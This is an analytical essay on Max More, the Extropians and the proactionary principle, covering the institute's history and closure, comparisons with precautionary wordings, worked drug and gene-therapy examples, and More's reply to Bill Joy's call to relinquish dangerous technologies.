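# Max More, the Extropians and the Proactionary Principle

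## Who were the Extropians, and why did their institute close in 2006?

The Extropians were a circle of transhumanists, most of them libertarians, who gathered around the philosopher Max More in California at the end of the 1980s. Transhumanists believe that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Extropians are transhumanists who share the values More set out in his Principles of Extropy. Their name comes from "extropy", a word More's friend Tom Bell coined in 1988 as the opposite of entropy. It is a metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve.

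The Extropians' main goal was human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities or lifespan beyond what treating illness requires. They came to see the precautionary principle as a main obstacle. This principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective measures against a possible harm before scientists have established cause and effect. In 2004 More wrote a replacement, the proactionary principle, under which innovation is free by default and those who want to restrict it must justify doing so. Existential risk, meaning a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential, is the hard test for such a rule because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

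### From a magazine to an institute

More, then named Max O'Connor, was a student at Oxford and a pioneer in England of cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. In the late 1980s he moved to the University of Southern California for a doctorate in philosophy. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), his new surname was a reminder of his goal, "always to improve, never to be static". At the university he met Bell, another graduate student, who wrote as T.O. Morrow. In the late summer of 1988 they published fifty copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) reports that the magazine had several thousand subscribers by 1997, when it moved to the web.

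Accounts differ on when the institute began. *Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006), the letter that announced its closure, gives 1990. Hughes gives 1992, and the institute's own *Transhumanist FAQ* gives 1988, the year the magazine started. The letter is probably the best guide, since the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More, who wrote it, was the institute's president and More's wife.

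Most Extropians only ever met one another on the movement's mailing list, which opened in 1991 and drew thousands of subscribers over the next decade. The Observer (1995) reported that the movement also had T-shirts, a special handshake and a greeting, "Upward and Outward!"

The conferences brought in better-known people. Extropy Institute's *Extro Conferences* lists programmes from 1994 to 2001, with keynotes by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The 1999 meeting in Berkeley dealt almost entirely with life extension and genetic engineering. The mood was more embattled by the fifth conference, held in San Jose in June 2001. Its organisers complained of a "growing swell of opposition and fear", named the computer scientist Bill Joy among the opponents, and described the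 event as part of a "cultural counter-offensive". They also acknowledged that artificial intelligence, bioengineering and nanotechnology had dangers, and one panel, which included the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed how to ensure friendly superintelligence.

### The Principles of Extropy

More kept revising his statement of values. Version 3.11, from September 2003, was current when the institute turned its attention to the precautionary principle. That version has seven headings: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking.

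More (2003) made the case for enhancement mostly in the first, second and fourth of his *Principles of Extropy*. Under perpetual progress, he called for an open-ended lifespan and thought it absurd to accept "natural" limits to life meekly. Under self-transformation, he asked for research into controlling the ageing process and for augmentation of the body and nervous system. Under intelligent technology, he described machines and medicines as means of transcending harmful traits inherited from biology and culture. He added that "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies makes sense", but in the same sentence warned against stifling advancement. Under practical optimism, he already used the word "proaction" for optimism that leads to action.

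More's political views appear in his principles of open society and self-direction. His open society rests on voluntary relationships and exchanges, and he denied that any group of experts could understand and control a whole economy. Self-direction goes further. Individuals, he wrote, must be free to weigh the risks of experimenting on themselves, and should resist anyone who tries to impose a judgement of what is safe or effective. Taken literally, that would rule out much of what a drug regulator does. He declared coercion of "mature, sound minds" unacceptable, whether for their own protection or for the good of the whole, but made an exception for self-protection. This exception is large because it presumably covers technologies that endanger bystanders, and More did not explain there how grave or certain the danger has to be.

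He denied that any of this added up to a political programme. The Principles, he wrote, "do not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or policies", and the institute never formally adopted a political philosophy. Its FAQ allowed for Extropians who wanted government subsidies for basic science, others who wanted a minimal state, and a few who would turn law-making into a market. But it ruled out Stalinist, socialist, fascist and theocratic Extropians. In *Re: The FAQ is (not) completed!*, a post to the mailing list, More (1999) conceded that open society and self-direction might well mean "in practice something like a libertarian view", but insisted that someone who believed in subsidised research could still belong.

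Earlier versions were more explicit. Up to version 2.6, the last of the five principles was spontaneous order, which endorsed decentralised and voluntary coordination in terms that Hughes traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. Version 3.0 replaced it with open society and self-direction. Hughes, a transhumanist who criticises libertarian transhumanism, dates the change to 2000 and reads it partly as a response to criticism, though More's copyright notice on version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* is from 1998 (More, 1998).

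The membership changed less than the text did. In a poll of list participants in early 2002, 56 per cent described themselves as libertarians or anarchists; more than 80 per cent were men and over half were under thirty. Participants chose whether to respond, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but outsiders also saw the group as libertarian. When the institute closed, a libertarian blogger mourned it in *Extropy Institute closing doors* (History News Network, 2006) as one of the most intriguing "libertarian organizations".

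Ben Goertzel, an artificial intelligence researcher who knew several Extropians, thought this alliance of technology and politics was the group's real fault. He admired their courage and shared their anger at governments that forbid people to experiment with their own minds and bodies, but he could not accept their "simplistic, uncompassionate libertarian philosophy". He cited Moravec's remark that the social consequences of robotics hardly mattered, since humans would be left behind anyway, and a friend's half-serious proposal to meter air and let those who could not pay suffocate. When Goertzel suggested on the mailing list that compassion was an ethical universal, he received some flames and some refutations in the style of Rand, then silence. He also noted that the Extropians wrote little about how new wealth was supposed to reach the poor.

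These anecdotes about a few people and one thread cannot show what most Extropians felt about the poor. The 2003 Principles do contain a partial answer to the charge. Under the principle of self-direction, More called benevolence a virtue that should guide dealings with others. He defined it as a disposition to help and denied that it involves any obligation to sacrifice one's own interests. He also insisted that liberty must come with personal responsibility. This answers the accusation of coldness but does little to address Goertzel's practical worry about people who cannot afford the new technologies, because a disposition to help does not entitle them to anyone's help. The institute's FAQ listed a question about how the poor and disabled would fit into a transhumanist future. In a surviving copy the question has no answer, but neither do many others there, including the one on the dangers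 of biotechnology and machine intelligence.

### "Beyond Therapy" and the Vital Progress Summit

In October 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had set up under the ethicist Leon Kass, published *Beyond Therapy*, giving opponents of enhancement an official text. The report dealt with uses of biotechnology that go beyond healing: choosing a child's sex, building muscle, slowing ageing, blunting painful memories and brightening mood.

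The council began with the familiar worries that a drug strong enough to improve one system of the body is probably strong enough to damage another, that athletes and students who use enhancers gain an unfair edge, and that the rich may buy advantages that the poor cannot. It did not press any of these very hard. It noted, for instance, that new technologies often get cheaper, so the poor may gain in absolute terms even while the gap widens.

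The council's remarks on liberty are more interesting because they address the libertarian's own concern with freedom. It accepted that open coercion is a small risk in a free society, but worried that a permitted enhancement can become "practically mandatory" once enough people use it. If most children take a memory drug, a parent who withholds it may look neglectful. If every other lineman is on steroids, the clean player risks injury. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they may leave everyone worse off, or more alike. More's principle of self-direction doesn't obviously address this problem, since nobody is forcing anyone. The council also raised a more basic question, whether these enhancements are good to want at all, which would remain even if the techniques were safe and equally available. It denied that it was condemning biotechnology, and it welcomed medical uses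 outright.

The Extropy Institute called the report "ultraconservative" and organised a reply, the Vital Progress Summit, which Vita-More chaired online from 15 to 29 February 2004. Keynote participants wrote opening statements, "catalyst" participants debated them, and anyone else who had joined could comment. According to the institute's press release *Artists for Smart Biotechnology!* (2004), the organisers aimed from the start to counter both the report and the use of the precautionary principle to turn the public against biotechnology.

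A second release, from the Extropy Institute (2004), listed thirteen keynote speakers. More credited ten of them in *The Proactionary Principle*, the first public draft of his principle: himself and Vita-More, Kurzweil, the ageing researchers Aubrey de Grey and Roy Walford, the science journalist Ronald Bailey, the nanomedicine author Robert Freitas, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, the law professor Michael Shapiro, and Gregory Stock, who ran a programme on medicine and society at the University of California, Los Angeles. He thanked the other three as supporters: Minsky, the biotechnology executive Michael West and the biologist Lee Silver. No member of the President's council is on either list.

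That may be why some of the debate did not address the council's arguments. Kurzweil's keynote, *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), focused on engineered pathogens, runaway self-replicating nanobots and "unfriendly" AI, which he considered the most daunting danger. He rejected giving up whole fields of research and asked for faster work on defences, along with ethical and legal standards. He was replying to Bill Joy and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, and did not discuss the council's arguments about conformity or about whether the ends are worth having.

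The organisers had promised a concise response to the precautionary principle, a policy and values statement against "Beyond Therapy", and a collection of links and resources, with school and college course materials to follow. They delivered the first of these. By May 2004, *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, had reported that the idea came together at the summit and quoted More's wording. The policy statement and the course materials are harder to trace, and Vita-More mentioned neither when she listed the institute's achievements two years later.

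A second summit almost certainly never took place. The institute's conference page lists it as "Scheduled for Winter 2005", with no programme or speakers. Vita-More's 2006 list of past events includes the 2004 summit and the five Extro conferences, but nothing later. It also omits a sixth Extro conference, which the FAQ described as in planning.

### The closure

Vita-More posted the closing letter to the mailing list on 3 May 2006. She wrote that the board considered the institute's mission "essentially completed" and had voted unanimously to close. The website would become a reference library on transhumanism. She referred members to a Strategic Plan 2006 for the factors behind the decision and did not repeat them in the letter.

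The institute's claim to have completed its work is defensible by its own goals, which were to develop a philosophy of transhumanism, encourage debate about improving the human condition, and build a culture of activists. All three existed by 2006. But an organisation could declare goals like these met at almost any time, and the board had been planning another summit as recently as 2005, which suggests it did not yet consider the work finished.

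Cordeiro, a member of that board, later gave less flattering reasons. In *The Principles of Extropy*, written for the idea's twenty-fifth anniversary, he repeated the official explanation but put "little financial support" and being too far ahead of the times before it. He gave no figures, but his account fits with signs of strain several years earlier. In an October 2000 message, *ExI memberships*, More offered a free year to members who felt they had not had value for their money, and hoped for an institute that depended less on him. At the end of 2001, in *What can we do for you?*, he was still asking what members wanted.

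The blogger at Fight Aging!, who had joined the longevity movement through the institute's forums, thought the announcement was late. In *Chapter's End*, he called it a "post-hoc official stamp" on something that had ended a few years earlier, when it became clear that the institute would not try to expand as the Foresight Institute had. But he agreed with the board. Radical life extension had moved from small forums to the evening news, and around the time More settled the text of the proactionary principle, the blogger had written to him privately that the original goals were essentially achieved.

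The three explanations are compatible. Most likely, the institute had done what a small society of enthusiasts could do and lacked the money, and perhaps the will, to grow. By then transhumanists could also join the World Transhumanist Association, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had organised in the late 1990s and which was more open to people who were not libertarians.

The board wanted to keep the proactionary principle. Vita-More wrote that it stood "first and foremost" in the Strategic Plan as the concept with the most potential to be of service, and that the next step was to make it known worldwide and build a network around it. The libertarian magazine Reason wished the founders luck with the campaign. Its article *Extropy Institute Closes* reduced the principle to "move forward and allow human creativity to solve new problems as they arise", a slogan that leaves out the procedure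 More had written for weighing risks against benefits.

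## What does the proactionary principle say, and how would it decide a case?

More posted the fullest statement of that procedure to the Extropians' mailing list on 8 November 2005 and asked for comments before he published it more widely. It opens with a paragraph on the value of innovation and then lists ten components. These overlap a good deal and are easier to follow when grouped by purpose than in More's order.

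### The ten components

More starts from the premise that the freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He concludes that anyone who proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof, meaning that they must supply the evidence for it. If neither a regulator nor a manufacturer has conclusive evidence, the manufacturer can go ahead.

Half of the components concern how to assess a technology. Decision-makers should use a structured, explicit method based on science rather than "emotionally shaped perceptions", and publish how they made their forecasts. They should consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose by giving the technology up and what they would use instead. They should hear from everyone affected, keep their methods as simple as the problem allows, and treat natural and technological risks alike. More's (2006)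 example of unequal treatment was farming, where people scrutinise gene-spliced crops but rarely the natural fertilisers that run off the fields. He was especially keen for organisations to appoint a devil's advocate to build the case against their own plans, and thought almost nobody did this.

More gave an order of priority for dealing with several threats at once. Intelligent life comes before other species, human health before the environment "within reasonable limits", immediate threats before distant ones, and proven threats before hypothetical ones. He also wanted to choose the measure with the highest "expectation value", his term for expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But he proposed to find it by favouring more certain threats over less certain ones, which is not how expected value works. A 1 per cent chance of 5,000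 deaths counts as 50 deaths, which is worse than a certain loss of 40, but under his rule the certain loss would take priority. More also did not explain what to do when his priorities conflict, as they do for a harm that is both irreversible and speculative.

Decision-makers may consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". If the activity also brings benefits, they discount the harm by how well people could adapt to it. Any restriction must be in proportion to the probable effects. More gave no numerical threshold for "significant". He also asked officials to let people make their own tradeoffs wherever feasible, which would often mean a warning label instead of a ban.

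The last component is a trigger that makes decision-makers revisit the decision once conditions may have changed. The writer Kevin Kelly built his own version of the principle around this idea. On his blog, The Technium, he argued that nobody can ever declare a technology "proven safe", so people should try it immediately and keep testing it for as long as it exists. More's version was more cautious, since he also wanted forecasts and expert review before people tried a technology.

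More maintained in 2006 that his principle had no inherent bias against either innovation or caution, but his rule on the burden of proof makes that hard to accept. Who bears the burden matters mainly when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new technology. The default then determines the decision, and More's default is to go ahead.

### Seven points, ten components, and a missing book

Version 1.0, from 2004, had seven points and already included the burden of proof, the equal treatment of natural risks, the value of lost opportunities and the test for restrictions, in much the same words. But in the opening paragraph More imposed duties only "when restrictive measures are proposed", so they fell mainly on would-be regulators. In version 1.2, of 29 July 2005, he extended them to anyone deciding whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology. He also asked people to give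 the freedom to innovate "a high priority", where he had earlier told them to "protect" it. These small edits are probably the most important changes he made, because they turned a principle that protected innovators into something closer to a procedure for everyone.

Version 1.2 also added openness, simplicity and periodic review. More said it had nine components but listed ten. The climate scientist Judith Curry repeated the miscount years later when she drew on that version for climate policy (Curry, in *Proactionary principle*). In November 2005 More merged two overlapping lists of priorities and added respecting tradeoffs, so the total stayed at ten.

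A little over two years later, in *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, More (2008) dropped the priority of intelligent life over other species and asked for restrictions to be as narrow as possible while still working. He also fixed the review clause, which in 2005 had required only that the review come late enough for conditions to have changed, by adding that it should come soon enough for correction to be affordable. He offered a slogan for people in a hurry: "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open."

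By his own account, More was halfway through a book about the principle in November 2005. In August 2010 he posted its second chapter on his blog in six parts, as *The Perils of Precaution*, and promised sections of chapter 4, on the principle itself. That December he announced that he was taking over as head of Alcor, a cryonics organisation. The book seems never to have appeared, but More (2013) published a ten-page chapter in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* that reduced the principle's ten components to five and moved the burden of proof to a preamble.

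The two substantive additions in that chapter are that those responsible for harm should make restitution swiftly and that greater uncertainty weakens the case for major policy changes. The second is almost the reverse of the precautionary principle, whose supporters hold that uncertainty is no reason to delay action.

### The six objections

More made the same case against the precautionary principle with versions 1.0 and 1.2. He argued that its users imagine the worst that a new technology could do while assuming that holding back is harmless. In his view, they chase hypothetical dangers and neglect established ones, such as infection and hunger. They treat regulation as free of side effects, although costly rules make people poorer and poorer people tend to die sooner. In 2010 he cited an estimate of one additional death for every $7.25 million of regulatory costs. He also argued that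 they overlook the benefits of technology and favour nature over humanity. They portray innovators as reckless, then make them prove safety. And they bypass the common law, which bases liability for injuries on how foreseeable the risk was, and instead impose something like an injunction without a court.

How much of this holds depends on which version of the precautionary principle More was attacking, and he quoted more than one. The Wingspread Statement, drawn up by a group of scientists and activists in 1998, covers any "threats of harm to human health or the environment". It calls for precautionary measures even where cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, covers only "serious or irreversible damage", and under it a lack of full scientific certainty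 is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". More also quoted, without naming a source, a sentence that would forbid every new technology until science had proved it harmless. That goes well beyond Wingspread, where "measures" need not mean a ban.

Most of the six objections apply to the Wingspread wording. It has no test of cost, doesn't mention benefits, sets no threshold for how serious a harm must be, and shifts the burden of proof.

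More's objections do much less damage to the Rio wording. Officials who must choose cost-effective measures have to ask what a measure costs, and if lost lives and lost benefits count as costs, they can no longer treat regulation as free. The Rio wording also doesn't require innovators to prove safety. It removes one excuse for delay, but somebody still has to show that the threat is serious and the measure cost-effective. More's complaint about worst cases still has some merit, because the wording sets no minimum probability for a "threat". His complaint about the common law applies to any rule that lets officials act before an injury, including his own provision for restrictions.

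More replied that all versions are "systematically skewed against economic and technological progress". In *The Perils of Precaution*, More (2010) granted that the most modest form, not waiting for scientific certainty, is "entirely reasonable" out of context. But he thought it gave no guidance, since the effects of restrictions are uncertain too. He added that advocates rarely include a test of cost, perhaps because most of them want to stop a technology rather than maximise welfare. His best evidence came from Brazil, where a judge in 1998 interpreted the Rio wording in a way that kept transgenic crops out of the whole country. The careful wording of the weak rule gives no protection if judges read it as the strong one.

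That is a fair complaint about how people use the rule, but it does not refute the rule, and a hostile judge could misuse More's word "significant" in the same way. More had conceded in 2006 that the precautionary principle favours nature only in how people use it, not explicitly. He also tended to compare his own best text with his opponents' crudest. The philosophers of science policy Holbrook and Briggle (2013) point out in *Knowing and acting* that the European Commission's guidance of 2000 already combined precaution with proportionality, cost-benefit analysis and continued monitoring. More knew of similar efforts, and called some of the European Environment Agency's twelve guidelines of 2001 excellent, but objected that advocates of precaution ignored them.

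So More has a good case against the strong form of the precautionary principle, but he shows only that people can abuse the weak form, as they can most rules.

### An invented drug

More thought that drug approval showed the bias most clearly. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who approve a harmful drug face hearings and perhaps the end of their careers. If they delay a good one, hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting. An invented example shows how officials would act under each rule.

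Suppose a new drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. There is a 1 per cent chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 5,000 people in total, so the expected loss is 50 lives. Three more years of testing would certainly reveal any defect and let the maker remove it, but 3,000 people would die in the meantime. The table compares releasing the drug now with waiting, and counts lives saved or lost relative to waiting.

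| Choice | No defect (99%) | Defect (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 3,000 saved | 3,000 saved, 5,000 killed | 2,950 saved |
| Test for three years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Wingspread wording, the officials would almost certainly wait. The drug raises a threat of harm, so its maker has to show that it is safe, which is impossible while a 1 per cent doubt remains. The 3,000 deaths are not counted, because they are caused by a disease and not by the "activity" under review. The officials could choose a milder measure than delay, but the wording gives them no reason to.

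The Rio wording also applies if it is extended from the environment to medicine, since 5,000 deaths are serious and irreversible. But the officials may take only cost-effective measures, and losing 3,000 lives to save an expected 50 is not cost-effective. They would release the drug and look for precautions that would lose fewer lives. If close tracking of patients could catch the defect after the first 500 deaths, it would save an expected 45 lives without delaying anyone's treatment.

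More's rule, like the weak precautionary rule, leads to release. The officials carry the burden of proof and have to count the 3,000 deaths in full, so they cannot justify the delay. They would warn patients, let them choose, and set a date for reviewing the evidence. Only the strong precautionary rule leads to delay. On these figures, testing would prevent more deaths than it caused only if the chance of a defect exceeded 60 per cent.

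The two rules may disagree when the harm is larger but just as unlikely. If the defect would kill five million people, the expected loss is 50,000 lives, and three years of testing is plainly worth the loss of 3,000. The Rio wording now supports the delay. More's rule might not, because he allowed restrictions only for harms of significant probability, and 1 per cent may or may not qualify. If it doesn't, the rule bars officials from even considering a delay, however many people might die. More's opening paragraph favours measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts", which suggests that he would have wanted the test, even though his clause on restrictions might not allow it.

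### Gene therapy after 1999

*The Perils of Precaution* includes the real case of a patient who died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. More wrote that the FDA responded with "excessive precaution" and that this set back gene therapy by years in the United States and beyond. He thought the agency could have insisted on better informed consent or added safeguards "without halting all research".

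The patient was Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old with a rare liver disorder, who died four days after the treatment. The FDA stopped his trial at once, and in January 2000 it put the university's other gene therapy trials on hold. According to Thompson (2000), who edited the FDA's magazine, the agency also suspended trials at one Boston hospital and two studies by Schering-Plough. Some other groups paused voluntarily. But the FDA did not halt all research in the field. By then, researchers around the world had launched more than 400 gene therapy trials.

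The agency's reasons were also stronger than More implied. The FDA (2000) told the university that it had based the hold on "numerous serious deficiencies" that a recent inspection had found in how the institute supervised its trials. Gelsinger's ammonia level should have excluded him from treatment. The researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in two earlier patients, and had not mentioned the deaths of monkeys in the consent discussions. Two years later the FDA (2002) accused the lead investigator of having "repeatedly and deliberately violated federal regulations". The 2000 letter also listed what the institute had to submit before it could resume.

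The government introduced new safeguards rather than relying on a halt alone. In March 2000 it announced stricter monitoring and meetings at which researchers would share safety results, and the FDA began random inspections of 70 trials. The government had reason to look beyond Pennsylvania, because researchers in one common type of gene therapy trial had reported fewer than 5 per cent of serious adverse events to the National Institutes of Health in the way the rules required.

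More was right that the field suffered. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* makes the same judgement in its title. But it is hard to say how much the FDA caused this. Volunteers stayed away after the revelations, and results had been poor for years before Gelsinger died. A year later, the university applied to resume only two of the eight halted trials. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (2001), its provost said the scientific rationale for many of the trials had passed.

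The case therefore does little to support More's argument. The harm had already happened, the evidence of misconduct was specific, and the holds covered a small part of the field. A regulator who followed the proactionary principle could have imposed much the same holds.

More's example of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield is better. Wyeth withdrew it in 1999, nine months after launch, because it was linked to bowel obstruction. One report put the risk at perhaps one extra case per 32,000 infants, while rotavirus was killing about 600,000 children a year worldwide. A risk that looks unacceptable in a country with good hospitals may be well worth taking in one without them, and More wanted people to be free to make this kind of tradeoff. But he overreached in claiming that the decision "killed millions of children". By his own figures, about three million children died of rotavirus in the five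 years without a vaccine. RotaShield would have had to prevent two thirds of those deaths, starting almost immediately, to save two million children.

### Are the two principles really opposites?

Holbrook and Briggle think the two principles differ in degree and lie on one continuum. They start from the familiar contrast, in which precaution treats a technology as guilty until proven innocent and proaction treats it as innocent until proven guilty. They argue that More could present the principles as polar opposites only because he described an extreme form of precaution that nobody seriously proposes. More did not advocate acting in total ignorance, and his opponents do not want to end all industry. The example of the invented drug supports their view as far as the Rio wording of the precautionary principle is concerned.

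Holbrook and Briggle also argue that neither principle is a decision procedure. *Knowledge kills action*, a later version of their essay, illustrates this with hydraulic fracturing, the injection of fluid underground to release oil and gas. The worst outcome for an environmentalist is pollution, and for an investor it is a poor return, so the two could recommend opposite policies and both claim to be taking precautions. Holbrook and Briggle also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who called the precautionary principle "deeply incoherent" because precautions create risks of their own. More makes the same point when he suggests, half-jokingly, applying the precautionary principle to itself.

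Briggle went further in an exchange with Steve Fuller, a sociologist sympathetic to More's idea. He wrote that it makes sense to call a person "a proactionary", but not to speak of "THE proactionary principle" as though it were a formula for making policy (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues (2013), in *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's 'Knowing and Acting'*). Fuller's work gives this some support, because his politics are very different from those of most Extropians: he wants a reformed welfare state that rewards citizens for taking risks and protects them when the risks go badly.

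Holbrook and Briggle are right that More's text leaves much to judgement, but they underrate the burden of proof. They prefer to discuss a "burden of risk", and to settle case by case who pays for the studies, how much evidence is enough and who answers for any harm. Those are good questions, but officials often have to decide before anyone has answered them. They must then rely on a default, and the strong precautionary rule and More's rule have opposite defaults. Governments have written precaution into treaties and laws since the 1980s, but Holbrook and Briggle found in 2013 that no official policy cited the proactionary principle.

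## Why did More refuse to put catastrophe first?

More worked out his answer to the largest technological dangers four years before he wrote the proactionary principle, in a reply to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had proposed in Wired magazine in April 2000 that humanity stop developing certain dangerous technologies and pursuing the knowledge behind them, a policy he called relinquishment. More thought this unworkable and "ethically appalling", and most of what he has since said about AI builds on the reasons he gave in that reply.

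### Joy's warning

Joy had spent his career building computers and software, and in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) he credited genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with "untold promise". But he feared them because, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-replicating organism or machine could multiply out of control. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas he expected knowledge alone to be enough for the new technologies, so that a small group or one angry person could cause destruction that had once required a state.

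Bill Joy expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030. He shared Moravec's fear that robots would displace people without malice, by competing for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving and admitted to being an optimist.

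Joy considered defences such as Drexler's proposed immune system for the planet, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but he rejected them. He thought Drexler's system might attack the biosphere. He saw relinquishment as the remaining option, and his precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international convention in 1972. He admitted that policing commercial technology would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and reduce people's privacy. He never listed the lines of research that would have to stop.

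### Would relinquishment work?

Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, More's reply to Joy, came out in May 2000. It begins with the claim that the world would never agree to Joy's plan, because six billion people would have to forgo wealth, cures and military power. Governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. More called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought enforcing it would produce a "frightening dystopia".

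More expected the danger to grow if only some countries gave the technologies up, because the careful ones would leave the work to the reckless. "Unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament", he wrote. He wanted open societies to move faster and to work on defences against nanotechnology, engineered pathogens and runaway superintelligence. But he accepted what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, in which developers avoid a dangerous design when a safer one exists. Drexler, for instance, had recommended nanomachines that stop working unless someone feeds them a rare ingredient.

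This is probably the strongest part of More's case. Joy's own precedent supports it, since the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and secretly went on making biological weapons. But disarmament is a good analogy only for dangers that come from deliberate use. A country that masters nanotechnology first can perhaps defend itself against an enemy that masters it later, but its lead won't protect it from building a machine it cannot control. More also did not answer Joy's objection that the defences might be as dangerous as the weapons.

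Joy's reasoning reminded More of Pascal's wager. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward, while disbelief gains little and risks damnation, so belief is the better bet. More thought that Joy, like Pascal, "loads the dice", because Joy assumed that relinquishment would work and would require little sacrifice.

In terms of expected value, relinquishment is worthwhile if the fall in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the loss extinction would bring, exceeds what would be lost by going without the technology. If the probability does not fall, the size of the loss makes no difference. More rated the chances of a global ban as "practically zero" and thought a partial one would make disaster more likely. His real disagreement with Joy was over what a ban would achieve. The comparison with Pascal is a little unfair,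 though. Pascal's stakes are infinite, so they outweigh any probability, however small, whereas Joy was citing a risk of 30 per cent.

Fuller, the sociologist who took up More's principle, made a related charge in a 2016 essay for the transhumanist think tank IEET. He argued that the idea of existential risk had given the precautionary principle "a new lease on life" as a whole world-view, and he too compared it to Pascal's wager. But he assumed that humans cannot build anything capable of killing everyone, which rules out the case in dispute.

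### The "serial extinction"

More thought Joy had overlooked the people who were already dying. More wrote that he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". He predicted that future generations would be appalled that crowds had protested against modified crops but never in favour of research on ageing.

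Suppose, using invented round figures, that ageing kills 30 million people a year in a world of six billion, and that relinquishment would delay a cure by ten years. During the delay, 300 million people would die, or 5 per cent of the population. If only people now alive count, relinquishment is justified only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks it would not lower the risk that much should side with More, while someone who accepts Leslie's estimate of 30 per cent and thinks relinquishment could reduce it to 20 should side with Joy.

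So the argument is serious, but it can't settle the question until somebody estimates how much the delay would improve safety. It also leaves out future generations, and Bostrom bases his case for making it a priority to prevent extinction on them.

A reader who put preventing catastrophe first could accept More's argument up to this point if they shared his view of the facts. His last argument was that relinquishment would not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress, even if it did improve the odds of survival. He found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who says that the cautious ask how man may be preserved, while he asks how man shall be overcome.

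This is coherent as a personal creed, and many mountaineers live by something like it. It is a much weaker reason for public policy, because the risk of extinction also falls on people who would rather be safe. Extinction would also end knowledge and progress. More's own Principles of 2003 made an exception to individual freedom for self-protection, and it is hard to think of a better case for using that exception than the risk of extinction.

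### Enhancement as a route to safety

More accepted that nanotechnology and runaway AI were dangerous, and did not think he was trading safety for progress. He granted that transhumanists "must continue to address" the threat of unfriendly AI. (He dismissed genetic engineering as an "insignificant danger" by comparison, which looks like a mistake now that biosecurity researchers worry about engineered pandemics.) But he disagreed with Joy's remedy, and with an emphasis on danger that he thought would frighten the public away from cures.

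More's own remedy was human enhancement. He found it more plausible that people would gradually add computing and robotics to their own bodies and minds, as Kurzweil predicted, than that intelligent machines would become a separate species and leave humans behind, as Moravec had imagined. He argued that the faster people absorb new technologies, which then "become part of us", the smaller the risk of runaway technology. This absorption would be partly economic, as organisations worked the new machines into their business, and partly physical, through direct links between the body and sensors, displays and computers.

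He also wanted to improve human motives. He thought evolution had left people irrational and destructive, and he called for research into the neural basis of emotion so that they could "debug human nature". In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he recalled that before he took any interest in accelerating technology, he had noticed how limited people are in wisdom and emotional development.

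If More is right, a ban on the dangerous technologies would also rule out the means of making people fit to handle them, and people don't have to choose between survival and enhancement. But enhancement protects people only if it keeps pace with the danger, and More gave no strong reason to expect that. So far it has not kept pace. By late 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, while brain implants remained largely a treatment for illness and disability. A government that wanted obedient citizens could also use a technique for rewriting motives.

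### From nanotechnology to the AI pause

More returned to the worst cases in a talk on nanotechnology in July 2005, which he published the next year. He spoke of "huge world-eating problems" alongside abundance and long life, and granted that human brains cope badly with "black swans", events so rare that nobody has experience of them. But he thought regulation would be least useful against the greatest dangers, because no terrorist would submit a nanotechnology weapon to the FDA or show it to the United Nations. He also thought a global regulator might impose the most restrictive policies on everyone else. He preferred industry standards, published scorecards and pressure from ethical investment funds.

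He was right about the terrorists, but they would ignore a scorecard too. Governments can at least restrict them indirectly by licensing the people who sell the materials and equipment. His remark about black swans is also a problem for his own side, because people who judge very rare disasters badly may ignore them as easily as exaggerate them.

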